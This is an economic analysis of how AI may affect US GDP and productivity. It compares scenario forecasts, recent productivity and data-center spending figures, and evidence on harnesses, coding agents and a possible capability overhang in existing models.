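Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year, workers would receive 60 percent of income and unemployment would be 3.8 percent. Kshirsagar, a technology policy researcher at Princeton, puts the GDP gains from AI in 2030 at about $540 billion, $2.8 trillion and $10.9 trillion.

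Hulten's formula gives most of the TFP result for the substantial scenario. In that scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, people use it 40 percent of the time, and it lowers the cost of labour by about 36 percent, or 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Labour makes up 60 percent of costs, so the TFP gain from the formula is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. The rest of the 8.3 percent GDP gain comes mainly from investment, since firms end up with 13.8 percent more capital than they would without AI. If the economy found it harder to add capital, the GDP gain could be as low as 6.4 percent. With unlimited capital at today's returns, it would be 10 percent.

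Even the modest scenario reaches a TFP gain of 0.7 percent by 2030. Acemoglu forecasts the same gain over a ten-year period that ends about four years later.

All three scenarios start from the estimate that AI had a part in 1.4 percent of work in mid-2026. That share would have to grow by about 35 percent a year to reach 4 percent by the start of 2030, by about 85 percent a year to reach 12 percent, and by 140 percent a year to reach 30 percent. In Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, about a quarter of US firms used AI, up from 18 percent in late 2025, an increase of roughly 40 percent. If AI keeps spreading to new firms at about that pace, this alone would be roughly enough for the modest scenario. For the substantial one, firms that already use AI would also have to use it for much more of their work.

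The starting figure is rough, however, because it combines records of one company's chatbot with a judgment, based on surveys of firms, about how often people use AI. If the true share was already 3 percent, the substantial scenario would need growth of only about 50 percent a year.

### What the scenarios leave out

Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates what the economy can produce but doesn't account for whether anyone can afford to buy it. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five people from cognitive occupations, such as office and professional work, is unemployed. They would presumably spend less, so other firms would sell less and might cut jobs too. The scenario's GDP gain is therefore probably too high given its own assumptions, unless governments transferred income to the people who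 lost out.

Other omissions could make the estimates too low. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and AI does little in it to speed up research. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, because AI raises research spending in the model only by raising GDP. If AI makes GDP 5 percent higher, research spending is also 5 percent higher, which raises TFP growth from 1 percent a year to at most 1.05 percent. Korinek and colleagues call this effect a likely lower bound, because the model omits some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

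Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, reports that some outside economists thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible.

The paper also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how much people will use it. With their answers as inputs, the model's median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent by 2030, very close to the substantial scenario. This result reflects what the public expects, but it is hardly independent support for the forecast. About 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suited it, while 49 percent thought it would at least halve the time those tasks take.

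### Furman's forecast

Furman expects a gain between these extremes. His best guess is that US labour productivity growth will rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, which he contrasts with the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

An extra percentage point of growth a year for four years would raise output per hour by about 4 percent. If output rises two and a half times as much as TFP, as in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, this requires a TFP gain of about 1.6 percent. AI would then need to take part in around 7 or 8 percent of all work by 2030, about halfway between the modest and substantial scenarios.

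But AI may not have to supply the full percentage point. Furman calculates that productivity has already grown by 2.1 percent a year since late 2019, and he does not think AI was necessarily the main reason. If the other causes last, AI needs to add only about 0.4 points to reach his forecast, which is close to what it adds to GDP growth in the modest scenario. That makes his forecast easier to meet, but meeting it would not prove that AI had done much.

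### Why the estimates differ

The table converts each estimate into an average addition to annual growth. For the three scenarios, it spreads the GDP gain over roughly four years.

| Estimate | Measure | Period | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | Ten years | 0.07 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Output per person | To 2040 | 0.2 |
| Anthropic Institute, modest | GDP | To 2030 | 0.4 |
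| OECD | Productivity | Ten years | About 0.5 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | Ten years | 0.7 |
| US executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | Sales per employee | Three years | 0.8 |
| Furman | Labour productivity | Not stated | Up to 1 |
| Goldman Sachs | Labour productivity | Ten years | 1.5 |
| Anthropic Institute, substantial | GDP | To 2030 | 2 |
| Anthropic Institute, extreme | GDP | To 2030 | About 7 |

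Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's are for TFP, and converting them to GDP would multiply them by about two and a half. Acemoglu's estimate would still be less than 0.2 points, and the extreme scenario would be about 40 times higher.

Three assumptions account for most of the spread: how many tasks AI can handle, how often people use it for them, and how much it saves each time. Compared with the modest scenario, the extreme one assumes 2.5 times as many tasks, 3 times as much use and about 2.7 times the saving (on the logarithmic scale). None of these differences is outlandish, but together they multiply the gain by 20. Better models can directly increase the number of tasks and the saving, while use also depends on managers, customers and regulators.

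The length of the forecast period matters almost as much. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points a year would raise output per hour by about 16 percent over ten years. The substantial scenario raises GDP by half that percentage, but in about four years, so its annual figure is higher. Beyond 2030, the main disagreement is over whether AI can speed up invention, which could keep growth high after firms have adopted the existing tools.

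An extra 1.5 points a year would lift productivity growth from its slow rate of about 1.5 percent to the 3 percent of the computer boom. Over four years, that would require a TFP gain of about 2.4 percent. If AI saves about 15 percent per task, which is Acemoglu's figure, it would have to be used in about 16 percent of all work by 2030. With the larger saving in the substantial scenario, it would have to be used in about a tenth of all work, still about seven times its estimated share in mid-2026.

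## What US productivity and GDP figures show so far

AI can raise GDP in two different ways. It raises productivity when people use it to get more done in an hour, and that gain lasts as long as they keep working that way. Companies' extra spending on data centers also adds to GDP, but only while it continues and only to the extent that it buys American goods and work. Commentators often lump the two together as growth "from AI". So far, US productivity has grown at a decent pace without much sign that AI is the main reason, and data centers have added far less to GDP than early headlines suggested.

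### The latest productivity figures

US businesses outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Output per hour rose about 0.9 percent during the quarter itself, and the more widely quoted 3.6 percent is how much it would rise if that pace lasted a full year.

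Scaling a quarter's growth up to a full year magnifies errors, so if the estimate of the quarter's output is wrong by 0.25 percent, the annual rate is wrong by a full percentage point. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put second-quarter growth at 1.4 percent, but by November it had raised this to 2.1 percent, The Tribune reports. The third quarter of 2025 looked strong at first, with an annual rate of 4.9 percent, but the increase over the previous year was only 1.9 percent, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

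Annual figures are steadier. The latest revised data show that productivity grew 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, according to *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a report in the Polish financial newspaper Parkiet. Both rates are well above the 1.5 percent a year of the 2007–2019 business cycle. But productivity growth has slowed since 2024, even though far more firms now use AI.

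### The dispute over 2025

In early 2026, before the official figures for the year came out, economists gave very different estimates of productivity growth in 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who co-developed the productivity J-curve, put it at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the past decade. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he argued that the economy was entering a "harvest phase", when firms' earlier investment in AI starts to raise output. He conceded that the data were noisy and that confirming a trend would take several more quarters. Brynjolfsson also co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI, so he has a financial interest in firms believing that it pays off.

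The Economist, in an article that Mint reprinted, estimated growth of about 1.9 percent, slightly below the long-run average and far below the rate during the internet boom.

The official figures that followed also varied. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had risen 2.8 percent between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Less than three weeks later, it lowered that figure to 2.5 percent and put the annual average at 2.1 percent, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). The Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives a much lower figure for TFP.

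| Estimate for 2025 | Growth | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson | 2.7% | Output and work in 2025, using early data |
| The Economist | 1.9% | GDP and all hours worked |
| Official, early March | 2.8% | Last quarter of 2025 with last quarter of 2024 |
| Official, late March | 2.5% | The same |
| Official, late March | 2.1% | Average for 2025 with average for 2024 |
| Official, November | 2.3% | The same |
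| Official TFP, March | 0.8% | Output with labour and capital combined |

The choice of period explains part of the spread. Growth was fastest in the second half of 2025. Comparing the last quarters of the two years captures all of that growth, while comparing annual averages captures only some of it, because productivity was still lower for most of 2025.

Brynjolfsson also used a more optimistic figure for GDP growth in the last quarter, an annual rate of 3.7 percent. The government's first estimate, published on 20 February, was 1.4 percent, which lowers output for the quarter by about 0.6 percent. The Economist's calculation covered the whole economy, including government, while the official productivity figures cover only businesses outside farming. Statisticians value much of the government's output at what it costs to produce, so measured productivity in government hardly grows.

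The official 2.3 percent is now about halfway between the two estimates. So Brynjolfsson was right that productivity had grown faster than in the previous decade, but his explanation is much harder to support. If a harvest had begun in 2025, productivity growth should have held steady or risen in 2026 as more firms finished reorganising. Instead, growth was slightly lower over the year to the third quarter.

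The Economist offered several other explanations for productivity growth in 2025. Tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low, which raised the average among the remaining workers without making any of them more productive. A sharp fall in temporary employment had a similar effect.

The Economist also calculated how much AI could have contributed to productivity. The share of work hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. If AI made those hours 15 to 30 percent more productive, the extra 1.6 points would have raised productivity by about 0.25 to 0.5 percent. The magazine considers even this estimate almost certainly too high, because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively.

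### Working harder or working better

Output per hour can also rise because people and machines are busier. Suppose a restaurant's ten employees serve 100 meals on a quiet evening and 120 on a busy one. Their productivity is 20 percent higher on the busy evening, although their skills and the kitchen are the same. If business slows again, the gain disappears.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco tries to remove this effect from TFP. Nobody can directly observe how hard a whole country is working, so its economists infer it, mainly from changes in the hours that each employee works. They call the result utilization-adjusted TFP. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives these annual rates for US businesses:

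| Quarter | Output per hour | TFP | Change in utilization | Adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.6% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.3% | −2.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.2% | −0.3% | 1.9% | −2.2% |

Over the four quarters, output per hour rose by about 2 percent. More intensive use of workers and machines contributed about 1.5 points, and extra capital and a better-qualified workforce contributed another 0.9. That leaves −0.4 points for everything else, including better technology.

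The series is too erratic to prove that American businesses became slightly worse at turning work and equipment into output, as this figure implies, and few people would believe that they had. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the adjusted figure at 0.07 percent for the four quarters ending just one quarter earlier. The adjusted figures are therefore good evidence against a large technology boom, but they can't show whether AI added a few tenths of a percent.

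A longer period gives a more believable result. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, finds that output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, up from 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022. Adjusted TFP grew 0.7 percent a year, up from 0.5 percent, so better technology or methods account for only about a fifth of the faster growth in output per hour. During the computer boom, TFP grew 2 percent a year.

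Most of the rest came from utilization and from more capital for each hour of work. Capital per hour can rise without faster investment if hours grow more slowly. CSIS emphasises that, up to 2025, output grew at about its pre-pandemic pace while labour growth slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. In the computer boom, by contrast, output growth jumped to about 5 percent a year. The latest data look more like the pattern up to 2025 than the boom, since output rose 2.3 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026 and hours rose only 0.2 percent.

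Slow growth in hours worked does not rule out AI as a cause of productivity growth, because a firm could use AI to produce the same amount with fewer people. If that were happening on a large scale, the industries that use AI most should have made the largest productivity gains.

### Do the industries that use AI most grow fastest?

Economists writing for the St. Louis Fed found that productivity growth had exceeded its earlier trend by more in industries where workers reported that AI saved them more time, such as information services and professional services. The Financial Times columnist Soumaya Keynes explains in *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?* how they made the comparison. The economists asked workers how much time AI saved them, then compared each industry's productivity growth between the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the second quarter of 2025 with its trend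 from 2015 to 2019. Adding another quarter of data made the relationship slightly stronger.

The old trend has to be subtracted because information companies have long been unusually productive and quick to adopt new tools, and would otherwise make AI look effective even if it did nothing. But subtracting it cannot remove the effects of any other changes in the same industries after 2019.

Technology companies, for example, hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut back. If a company has 110 employees for work that 100 could do, laying off the extra ten raises output per worker by 10 percent. CSIS tested this explanation across industries and found that the ones that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021 later had the sharpest slowdown in hours worked. It also tried six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations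 with Claude. None predicted where hours slowed or where productivity growth had sped up by 2024.

AI adoption is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Li finds that, of these sectors, only professional services contributed more to national productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 than it had from 2006 to 2019.

The three studies measure AI use differently and cover different periods. Li also looks at contributions to national growth, which depend partly on an industry's size. With only a few dozen broad industries to compare, a small real effect or a coincidence could show up in one comparison and not in the others. CSIS's productivity data end in 2024, when few firms used AI heavily and coding agents had barely appeared. Its result rules out an early boom but provides little evidence about 2026.

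Two further findings cast doubt on whether AI caused the pattern in the St. Louis Fed's comparison. In the Korean worker survey, people who said AI saved them more time did not report producing more, although workers producing more should be the main way that saved time raises an industry's output. Keynes also mentions that Tera Allas, an adviser at McKinsey, looked for a similar pattern in British data and found none. A more convincing test would check whether the same industries had already pulled ahead between 2019 and 2022. If they had, ChatGPT could not have been the original cause.

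### A pickup that began too early

Carollo and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that AI's effects on US productivity appear small so far, which fits their view that the recent pickup has mostly older causes. They finished most of the analysis in June, so it does not include the strong third quarter. Their staff paper does not represent the Federal Reserve's official view.

The timing supports them, because the period of faster average growth starts in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Money and Banking adds that growth in output per hour had picked up before investment in AI took off, so the new data centers could not have started it.

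However, an older form of AI may have helped. Keynes describes a study in which Jonathan Haskel and others compare US productivity growth before and after 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They estimate that making and using software accounted for as much as half of the increase in productivity growth from 2012–2017 to 2017–2024. That includes all kinds of software, so AI's share must be smaller.

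Carollo and colleagues think that AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that growth may rise over the next several years as firms learn to use it.

### What data centers add to GDP

Spending on data centers is much easier to see than any effect of using AI. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts this spending at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, including the computers and communications equipment inside them. Some of it would have happened anyway. In the third quarter of 2026, spending exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3 percent of GDP.

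Most of the equipment comes from abroad. Furman assumes that imports make up about 90 percent of spending on computers, 80 percent of spending on communications equipment, but only 10 percent of spending on construction, or about 75 percent overall. Of the extra 1.3 percent of GDP, then, about 1 point pays for foreign goods and about 0.3 points for American ones.

Furman put this spending into a large economic model that the Federal Reserve uses. The model also estimates indirect effects, such as construction workers spending their wages and the Federal Reserve raising interest rates to prevent inflation. These effects roughly cancel each other out. Furman finds that the data centers have raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

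The stock market has had an effect of similar size. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Shareholders who feel richer spend more, and including this spending raises Furman's estimate of the total gain in GDP to about 0.6 percent. The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from using AI.

These figures measure how much higher GDP is after more than two years of unusually high spending, so the data centers have added only about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth, or about 0.3 with the stock market boom. If the extra spending stayed at 1.6 percent of GDP, the share it is on course to reach by the end of 2026, the data centers' own effect on GDP would grow to about 0.45 percent by the end of 2028 and then level off, adding nothing more to growth unless spending rose again.

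Higher interest rates may also have discouraged other projects. Private investment outside data centers and their equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, according to Furman. Spending on other commercial construction, excluding power, fell by 13 percent in a year.

### From 92 percent to "basically zero"

In 2025, many people believed that AI spending was sustaining the US economy. The most striking estimate was that it had produced 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of the year. Furman made a similar calculation, whose result The Economist rounds to 90 percent, but he did not subtract imports.

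Suppose GDP grows by $100 billion while spending on AI data centers rises by $92 billion, of which $69 billion goes on imported equipment. The data centers add only $23 billion to GDP, and the rest of the economy adds $77 billion. Attributing the full $92 billion to data centers would make the rest of the economy's contribution look like only $8 billion, because the imports would be deducted from it instead.

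The timing made the share look even larger, because even a modest contribution is a large share of total growth when that growth looks weak. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that firms rushed to import goods in early 2025 before new tariffs took effect, which distorted the growth figures.

Later estimates for 2025 were much lower. An analysis co-written by Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the St. Louis Fed, put the share at 39 percent for the first nine months. She says this is probably the maximum, because it includes software and research that may have had nothing to do with AI. Joseph Politano, an independent analyst, subtracted imports and found that AI spending contributed about 0.2 points of the year's 2.2 percent growth, or roughly a tenth. Goldman Sachs put the contribution at "basically zero".

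Politano's estimate is close to what Furman's simulation implies, while Goldman's would be about right if nearly all the extra spending went on imports. Furman notes that trade data suggest a higher import share than he assumed. If imports made up 90 percent of the extra spending, the direct contribution to GDP would be only about 0.13 percent, even after more than two years. The difference between zero and 0.2 points of growth is well within the range of ordinary data revisions. On either estimate, data centers were not the main source of growth in 2025.

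The small net effect also limits how much of the 2025 productivity growth data centers can explain. Once imports are subtracted, AI infrastructure is too small to account for most of the increase in output, which weakens The Decoder's objection that the GDP growth Brynjolfsson cited might come largely from it. The infrastructure could still have contributed indirectly, because the added demand keeps workers and machines busier, an effect that the San Francisco Fed's adjustment removes.

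### If the boom reverses

In Furman's model, a bust works much like the boom in reverse. If the data-center boom ended and AI stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The economy would slow noticeably but not come close to a recession. Part of the lost spending would fall on foreign suppliers, who received most of the money during the boom.

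This prediction is probably closer to a mild case than a worst case. Furman stresses that one model is not definitive and leaves open whether the prediction is right. A crash could do more damage if it bankrupted heavily indebted companies and made lenders cautious, because sound businesses would then also struggle to borrow.

### How large an effect would show up

Productivity growth varies a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) gives official TFP growth of 3.9 percent in 2021, −1.1 percent in 2022, 1.6 percent in 2023, 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. The pandemic probably caused the largest swings. In calmer times, it is reasonable to assume a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so growth would be within a point of its trend in about two years out of three.

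Averaging over several years removes some of this noise. If the deviations are independent, the standard deviation of an average over n years is 1/√n points, or half a point over four years. By the usual statistical standard, an effect is clear when it is at least twice the standard deviation, so AI would have to add at least 2/√n points to growth in each of the n years.

| AI's addition to annual growth | Years before it would be clear |
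|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 400 |
| 0.5 points | 16 |
| 1 point | 4 |
| 1.5 points | About 2 |
| 2 points | 1 |

The Congressional Budget Office assumes that AI will add about 0.1 points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade, according to the Canadian bank BMO. National statistics could never confirm an effect that small. The OECD's forecast of about half a point would take until the 2040s to confirm. If AI began adding a full point a year in 2026, as Furman's forecast allows, the evidence would become clear around 2030. An effect large enough to repeat the computer boom would take about two years to confirm.

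These are minimum times because they assume that economists know how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Economists can only estimate this, and their errors can last for years. Money and Banking compared early estimates of how far the economy was from full capacity with today's estimates for the same quarters. The average difference was 1.2 percentage points, and from 2002 to 2014 the early estimates were always too pessimistic. More years of data do not average out an error that stays the same.

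The computer boom was hard to recognise at first. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy has entered a period of fast productivity growth. With data only up to 1997, the model's estimate was still uncertain, even though the boom had begun about two years earlier. With data up to the end of 2025, the model puts the chance at 57 percent based on output per hour and 21 percent based on adjusted TFP. Output per hour also gave the stronger signal in 1996 and 1997, so the present figures are compatible with an early boom, but equally with a temporary rise.

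Even a clear acceleration in productivity would not prove that AI caused it. Data on individual firms could help show whether AI was the cause, and could reveal smaller effects. If productivity growth at a typical firm varies by 20 percentage points from year to year, comparing 10,000 firms that use AI with 10,000 similar firms that don't could detect a difference of about 0.6 points in a single year. Researchers would still have to show that the firms using AI were not already better run. The Census Bureau already asks 1.2 million businesses about their use of AI, but according to Money and Banking, nobody can yet link a firm's answers to its output, prices and number of employees.

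## Whether large uses of existing models remain undiscovered

AI may have had little effect on output so far because people have barely begun to find out what current models can do. If so, output could keep growing for years even if new models stopped improving. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines a capability overhang as the difference between what the tools can do and what ordinary users do with them.

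### The case for hidden value

Most machines are built for a particular purpose, but a developer trains a language model on a huge range of text, and people learn afterwards that it can check a lease or plan a factory's shifts. Nobody, including the developer, has a complete list of its uses.

Finding a use for AI takes someone who knows a trade well enough to spot a problem and knows AI well enough to try it on that problem. Someone else may then have to build a product, test it and persuade cautious firms to buy it. This can take years, while developers now release new models every few weeks or months. A hospital that started testing a GPT-4 tool in 2024 might still be testing it when OpenAI retires the model. On this view, new models create possible uses faster than people can try them, so many would remain to be tried if model progress paused. A pause might even help, because firms could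 build on a model without expecting to redo the work six months later.

OpenAI has argued most often that large uses of existing models remain undiscovered. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) says that "it takes a community of people exploring these tools to find amazing new uses". Fortune (2026) reports that Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, has said that the models are powerful but most people and companies use them in shallow ways. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects this gap to persist. He told NPR that AI will get "really, really good" but make its way into the economy more slowly (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, 2026).

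heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that these companies earn more when customers use AI more. But Jason Furman also thinks people use only a small part of what existing models can do, which was one reason for the optimism he expressed to 冯 in July 2026.

### Unused is not the same as undiscovered

A capability overhang can consist of known uses that have not spread or uses that nobody has found. OpenAI's evidence is mostly about known uses. The company compared people on the same paid ChatGPT plan by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working through a problem. The user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and OpenAI's own staff averaged 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. Among active ChatGPT Enterprise users, 19 percent had never tried data analysis and 14 percent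 had never tried a reasoning model.

These figures are weaker evidence of undiscovered uses than they look. Someone who mainly wants recipes would not get seven times the benefit from having the model do seven times as much reasoning. The other 81 percent of Enterprise users had already tried data analysis, so most Enterprise users already knew about the tool.

Known uses could still add substantially to output. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI only about 10 percent of the time when doing tasks it could help with, which raised TFP by about 0.3 percent in total. If they used the same models for the same tasks 40 percent of the time, the gain would be about 1.2 percent. Spread over four years, the difference would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth and perhaps half a point to GDP growth.

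That is roughly a third of the gain needed to repeat the computer boom, assuming no new uses and no better models. If people used AI every time, TFP would rise by 3 percent, but they often have good reasons not to. For existing models to produce a boom by 2030, people would therefore probably need to find important new uses for them as well as adopt the known ones more widely.

### Better connections and redesigned work

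A firm can get more from the same model by connecting it to better tools and data. A chatbot without access to a firm's records can only suggest common reasons for a late delivery. If the firm connects it to the order database, it may find the actual reason.

The product around a model also affects how much work people hand over. Anthropic's June Economic Index report (2026) compared the company's ordinary chat and office products with Claude Code, which can work through a task on its own. To produce a blog post or article, the median chat or office conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took one human prompt. Even when both used a Sonnet model, Claude Code had more freedom to make decisions, by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more here than the model. However, people who choose Claude Code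 may simply be keener to delegate.

Other gains require people to reorganise their work, which is often slow. In Anthropic's study of its own staff, the agents that each employee directed were working six times as many hours as the employee by August 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Yet the agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question, make a decision or approve something. A team that let its agents make more routine decisions could get more done with the same model, if the agents made those decisions well.

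### How fast prices are falling

Falling prices can also create uses for existing models. If it costs $5 to check an invoice with AI and the check finds an average of $3 in errors, nobody will pay for it. At $1 it becomes worthwhile, even though the model is no better.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. The price per token is only a rough guide to the cost of a task, because newer models often use many more tokens for the same task.

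*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates what it costs to reach a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Among the models that offered the best value, that cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) shows that costs also depend on the software around a model. For one model, costs differed by a factor of three to four depending on that software.

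A newer estimate is much lower. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the price per token for a given level of ability fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months of that period. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task fell, but had little data on it. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

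| Estimate | Fall in price | Cost of a $10 job after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | 13 times a year | $0.06 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 times a year | $0.10 to $0.40 |
| Zhu | 40% a year | $3.60 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and different parts of the market. Gundlach and colleagues track the models that offer the best value, while Zhu includes all models on sale. A firm that keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model should see its costs fall faster than Zhu's figure suggests.

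Falling prices support the overhang argument less than they first appear to, because they depend heavily on new models. Zhu finds that the price of the same model fell by only about 7 percent a year. The rest of the decline came from new models that offered more ability at similar prices. If developers stopped improving models altogether, much of the fall in prices would stop too. Prices could keep falling quickly if only the best models stopped improving while smaller, cheaper ones caught up, or if chips became much cheaper.

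### Coding agents: the model or the product?

Coding agents are the most important new product since the chatbot. GitHub previewed Copilot, its autocomplete tool, in 2021. In spring 2023, hobbyists tried AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 set its own subtasks and work through them in a loop, but it often got stuck or repeated the same steps. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex that spring.

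An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and manages what it remembers. If better harnesses caused most of the recent progress in coding agents, those agents would be a good example of value hidden in existing models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent change in what AI could do in practice came from the harnesses Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models.

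Tests that change the harness but keep the model the same mostly suggest that a more elaborate harness adds little. METR (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare Claude Code with ReAct, a very simple harness in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 percent of statistical resamples, so there was no sign of a difference. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, 2026) tested one model with 35 successive releases of a coding harness and found that later releases used nearly twice as many tokens without a matching improvement in quality.

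Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses. For three of those models, the table shows how many of 45 hard programming tasks each completed. A range means repeated runs gave different results.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10–11 | 13–15 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23–24 | 20–21 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36–37 | 37 | 38 |

Changing the model made far more difference than changing the harness, even though one of the harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only one tool. Across all seven models, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13 percent of the tasks, the same share as running the same harness again. A harness can still suit one model unusually well, as OpenCode suited DeepSeek's model.

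Harnesses seem to have mattered more for older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved between 23.2 and 38.8 percent of a set of programming problems, depending on the harness. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was narrower, from 73.2 to 77.6 percent. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in one harness raised the score from 49.0 to 73.2 percent.

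Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about harnesses. In their data, the choice of harness explains more of the variation in performance at a given cost than the choice of model does. In the most extreme cases, changing the harness made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. But many of the harnesses were specialised for the test, and the study compared them with one general-purpose harness, so the advantage may not carry over to ordinary work.

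Cost may explain much of the disagreement. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) finds that switching harnesses changed a model's success rate by at most 8 percentage points, but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. A better harness may therefore add little to what a model can do but make it cheap enough to use.

Success rates also don't measure how convenient a product is. A programmer using a chatbot has to copy code back and forth, while an agent can open the files, edit them and run the tests itself. That convenience probably persuaded many programmers to hand over work that a chatbot could have helped with. Still, people had tried running models in a loop two years before Claude Code, and the idea became popular only once models could work that way reliably. The history of coding agents is therefore better evidence that people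 quickly build products for newly capable models than that old models have very valuable uses nobody has noticed.

There are some signs that people have found new uses since then. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) finds that people mostly use Codex for software, but that workers at OpenAI, who have adopted it most deeply, also use it for planning, recruiting and sales. If workers at other firms do the same, a tool built for programmers could become useful to a much larger group.

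### Two very large rewrites

Coding agents have also made some old ideas practical, such as rewriting a large working program in another language. Software companies usually avoid this because it can occupy a team for years while customers get nothing new.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days.

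GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) by the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer did most of the work, with a team's support. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a team a year or two. If that team had eight people at $200,000 a year each, it would have cost $1.6 million to $3.2 million.

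These are impressive savings, but rewrites suit AI unusually well. The old program shows what the new one should do, and engineers can run the same tests on both. A company designing a new product has neither advantage. Both projects also used recent models, so they don't show that the models of 2024 could have done the job if someone had tried. Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot, so both companies have a reason to publicise their successes.

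### Electric motors in factories

The electric motor is the best-known precedent for slow discovery. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power to the machines. The machines had to stand within reach of the shaft, even if that meant moving materials back and forth across the building.

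When electricity arrived, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some power but left the work unchanged. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

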